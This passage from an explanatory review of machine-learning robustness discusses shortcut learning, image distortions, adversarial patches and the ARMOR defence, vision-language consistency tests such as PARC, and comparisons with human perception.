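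Fragile features are compatible with a nearby decision boundary, since relying on them would put the boundary close to the input. They also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because separately trained networks are likely to learn the same patterns. Blur can cause a similar failure in detectors of AI-generated images by removing the fine traces they rely on. But blur mostly weakens or erases a pattern, while an attacker can reverse it so that it indicates the wrong answer.

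Errors on homophones and puns don't fit this account well, because word frequency and familiar joke formats are cues that people recognise too.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives correct answers on data like the training data but fails on other data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many problems of deep learning are symptoms of relying on shortcuts, and pointed to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features, such as the background or a texture, when these are enough to get the label right. They then fail when the same object appears somewhere else.

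The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied still help models classify new photographs from the same source, even though people can't see them. But many shortcuts are visible once someone points them out, such as the joke templates that RoBERTa probably learned from the old pun collection. The video models that reported a melting candle when the clip ran backwards probably relied on a similar cue, because candles in videos usually melt.

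Relying on word frequency is harder to classify as a shortcut. Writing "sale" because it is the more common word is the best policy when nothing else favours "sail", but it becomes a shortcut when the conversation is about boats and the recogniser ignores that context.

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) see signs of shortcut learning in both adversarial vulnerability and distribution shift, and hope to detect shortcuts by studying networks using topology. The paper outlines a research programme but doesn't yet show that one fix works for both problems.

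The idea is so broad that it is hard to test. After almost any error, someone can name a cue the recogniser might have used. Better evidence comes from removing the suspected cue or making it useless, as Zangari and Marcuzzo did with joke templates and as Kim and colleagues did with reversed video clips.

### Lost information and real ambiguity

Some errors need none of these explanations, because two different scenes or words can produce the same input, and then even a perfect recogniser has to guess. Blur can make a fence look the same as a plain wall, a quick event can fall between two selected frames, and "sail" and "sale" sound almost identical.

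Many real failures have mixed causes, and testing a better recogniser on the same input helps to separate them. For example, DINO-Detect succeeded on blurred pictures, which showed that other detectors had missed usable evidence. In the English homophone test, a missed word can count against Qwen3-ASR only if the conversation fitted that word.

The table gives the shared cause that best fits each failure and what it leaves unexplained.

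| Failure | Best-fitting shared cause | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faint adversarial noise | nearby boundary and fragile features | little |
| One altered pixel | nearby boundary, for near-ties | the large influence of some pixels |
| One-pixel shift | shortcuts learned from centred photographs | stride and aliasing |
| Motion blur | reliance on fine detail | detail that the exposure erased |
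| Fast movement in video | shortcuts learned from typical scenes | frames the software never selected |
| Homophones | shortcut, if the recogniser ignores context | two words that fit the same sound |
| False alarms on puns | shortcuts, such as joke templates | failure to check the second meaning |

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that training a network on one distortion did very little to help it with others, which suggests that these failures don't have one main cause. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, using a different distortion for each version. Every version beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but it rarely improved on the others and sometimes got worse.

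The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. To a person, the results look much alike. A network trained on all the distortions except one of these got only 11% to 14% of the pictures with the missing noise right. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. (The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and low in contrast, so they differed from the salt-and-pepper pictures in more than the noise.)

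Ford and colleagues found more transfer with milder distortions. They compared three networks of similar design on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C's corruptions. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially, and one was trained on images with Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy averaged over five corruption strengths.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
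|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (salt-and-pepper) | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 15 distortions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Here, training with one kind of noise helped a great deal with another. Differences in the strength of the distortions probably explain much of the disagreement with the 2018 result, since the ordinary network still got 53.3% right with impulse noise, while networks in the earlier tests were close to guessing. Although both kinds of training raised average accuracy, they made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast, and neither helped with motion blur.

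Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the trade-off by the scale of the detail that each kind of corruption disturbs. Noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so training with it pushes a network towards coarse patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. Training with noise lowered accuracy on motion blur by almost ten points, although the same reasoning suggests it might have helped, since blur removes fine detail. The drop may have occurred because a network needs different adjustments for noise, which adds false detail, than for blur, which removes real detail.

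DINO-Detect later coped fairly well with kinds of blur it had not trained on, but its pretrained encoder may deserve much of the credit.

Saving a picture in a compressed format can make a network misclassify it. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with noise on pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of them correctly, but only 10% when they used the published versions of the same pictures, which were saved as compressed JPEG files. The difference is hard to see, and no one had searched for a change that would cause errors. Results on ImageNet-C therefore depend partly on whether the experimenter used the compressed files.

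### From artificial distortions to natural changes

Artificial distortions are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial distortions transferred little or not at all to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs or neighbouring video frames. Training on larger and more varied collections of pictures helped with several natural tests, but much of the accuracy loss remained.

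Shankar and colleagues' tests on neighbouring video frames fit this pattern, since training on artificial distortions didn't reduce the loss of accuracy there either.

Familiar and unfamiliar data have since become harder to tell apart. The web pictures used to train models probably include blurred ones, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer proves that a model can handle something new. To test transfer, an experimenter now has to find a change that the training data lacked, which is difficult when the developer hasn't published that data.

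### A patch defence in motion blur

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a recogniser fail when it appears in the scene. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. The attacker places the patch on the car's roof, and YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, gives the car a low confidence score. A score above 0.50 normally counts as a detection.

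The ARMOR defence blacks out everything outside the boxes around the cars in the detector's training pictures, so the detector can't learn to rely on the background. It also puts patches of random colours on the cars. The last phase of training mixes in the original pictures, because a detector trained only on blacked-out ones tends to mistake ordinary background for cars. The street-camera training set had only 780 pictures.

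The defence worked well against patches in sharp pictures. When the attacker designed the patch against the defended detector, average confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.14 for a detector given only ordinary further training. Training with random patches alone raised the average from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the blacked-out pictures raised it to 0.59. This supports the shortcut account, since removing the background made the detector harder to fool. But the most effective of several redesigned attacks lowered the average to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

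To test motion blur safely, the team filmed three palm-sized toy cars driven by pull-back motors, with and without printed patches. The figures are average confidence scores.

| Detector | Moving car, no patch | Moving car with patch |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary further training | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ARMOR | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Even with blur, the patch still hid most cars from the two undefended detectors. ARMOR still resisted the patch, which lowered its average by only 0.06, but it was much less confident than the others when there was no patch. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur hurts ARMOR's performance because ARMOR relies heavily on the car's own appearance, which blur changes. An undefended detector can still use the surroundings.

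That would be a trade-off between two kinds of robustness, but the experiment can't confirm it because there are no results for sharp pictures of the same toy cars. ARMOR's confidence may have dropped because the cars were toys, not because the pictures were blurred. The scores also varied widely from picture to picture.

### The same models with changed pictures and changed wording

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 vision-language models with 11 changes to the picture or the question. In six of the seven question sets, the model sees two pictures side by side and must say, for example, which animal has longer fur. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as blurring the pictures or rewording the question. Others should reverse it, such as swapping the two pictures or asking which animal has shorter fur.

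Consistency is how often a model's answer stays the same or changes as it should. Schmalfuss and colleagues rescale it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect behaviour gives 1:

rescaled score = (raw score − score from guessing) / (1 − score from guessing)

If guessing gives 50%, a raw score of 90% becomes 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Accuracy rescaled in the same way averaged 0.49 on the unchanged questions.

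| Change | Should the answer change? | Consistency | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures blurred | no | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Pictures rotated by 90 degrees | no | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Pictures brightened | no | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Question turned into an instruction | no | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Question made wordier | no | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Pictures swapped | yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Correct picture replaced by a wrong one | yes | 0.00 | 0.33 |
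| "Not" added to the question | yes | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Opposite word used in the question | yes | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The models did much worse when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. This resembles the false alarms on puns, where a model kept its answer after the pun word was gone. But part of the difference may arise because replacing a picture creates a new comparison that is harder than the old one, so a model can fail on it without having ignored the change.

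Changing the pictures and changing the wording had similar effects. Average consistency was 0.70 for pictures and 0.71 for wording when the change should preserve the answer, and about 0.23 for both when it should reverse the answer. Models that did well with changed wording also tended to do well with changed pictures.

This doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because a strong model answers more questions correctly in every version, which makes it more consistent than a model that mostly guesses, whatever the experimenter changes. To show that robustness itself transfers, an experimenter would have to train a model to handle reworded questions and then test whether it also became more consistent on blurred pictures.

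### People on the same tests

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues also collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, then chose one of the 16 categories. They still did better than three leading networks of the time on nearly every distortion. The margin was small for low contrast and larger for blur, rotation and uniform noise. People and networks performed about equally only on simple colour changes, such as turning a picture grey.

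The networks also made different mistakes from people. In strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, whereas people spread their answers over the categories. Researchers still use these human answers, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026). But the three networks date from 2014 and 2015, and on the distorted pictures of *LAION-C*, the best recent models matched or outperformed the best human volunteer.

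People still do much better than models on some other tests, such as identifying camera movement. They also do much better at recovering Chinese idioms written in homophones, when compared with models that don't reason first. For real motion blur and for English homophones in context, there is no good human score to compare with the models' results.

Adversarial examples have some effect on people too. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess a computer's label for an adversarial image did better than chance on most of the images tested. But they were predicting the computer's answer, so they may not have misidentified the object themselves.

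In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations pushed people's answers towards the wrong category more than the same patterns did when flipped upside down before being added to the pictures. The first moments of human vision may therefore use some of the same patterns as a network. People can correct a first impression when they have more time, so the result doesn't mean that a person and a classifier are equally easy to fool.

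### Larger models, broader data and longer reasoning

Within a family of models, larger ones are usually more consistent. In PARC's tests, the consistency of InternVL2 models rose from 0.31 with about one billion parameters to 0.63 with eight billion, but only to 0.71 with 40 billion. Size predicted consistency poorly across families, since InternVL2 with two billion parameters did nearly as well as LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion.

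Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that the quality of the training data explains the differences between families. Cambrian-8B, trained on about ten million carefully selected examples, was more consistent than CogVLM Chat, trained on more than two billion mostly unfiltered ones (0.60 against 0.58). But that gap is very small, and the two models also differ in their design and language models. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a huge collection of pictures doesn't guarantee stability. OpenCLIP's flip rate after one-pixel shifts is about the same as ResNet50's, which also supports this claim.

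*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) found only small gains from model size. It tested whether nine models match a photograph better to its real caption than to one with a wrong object, colour or number. The medium-sized OpenCLIP model scored the real caption higher 89.8% of the time, and the largest did so 90.8% of the time. Two small SigLIP models managed only about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Lee attributes the low scores to how SigLIP is trained, but models that are good at classifying photographs should be able to tell "dog" from "cat", so someone should repeat this test before drawing conclusions from it.

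Newer models make fewer errors, but the errors can follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-4.1 when meaningless text preceded a question. Qwen3-ASR made far fewer errors than Whisper on Mandarin homophones, but still did much worse on uncommon words than on common ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size, since the newer models also differ in data and training.

Longer reasoning helps when the model has the information and needs an intermediate step to use it. It helped greatly with the idioms written in homophones, but not with the disguised insults, where GPT-4o reasoned about the literal meaning instead of the sound. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers, but it still labeled many of the non-puns built on joke templates as puns.

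There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps with changed pictures. Asking a model to check its answer fixed only a minority of the errors caused by dividing the image into tiles differently. More reasoning can't recover a detail that blur erased or an event that happened between two frames.
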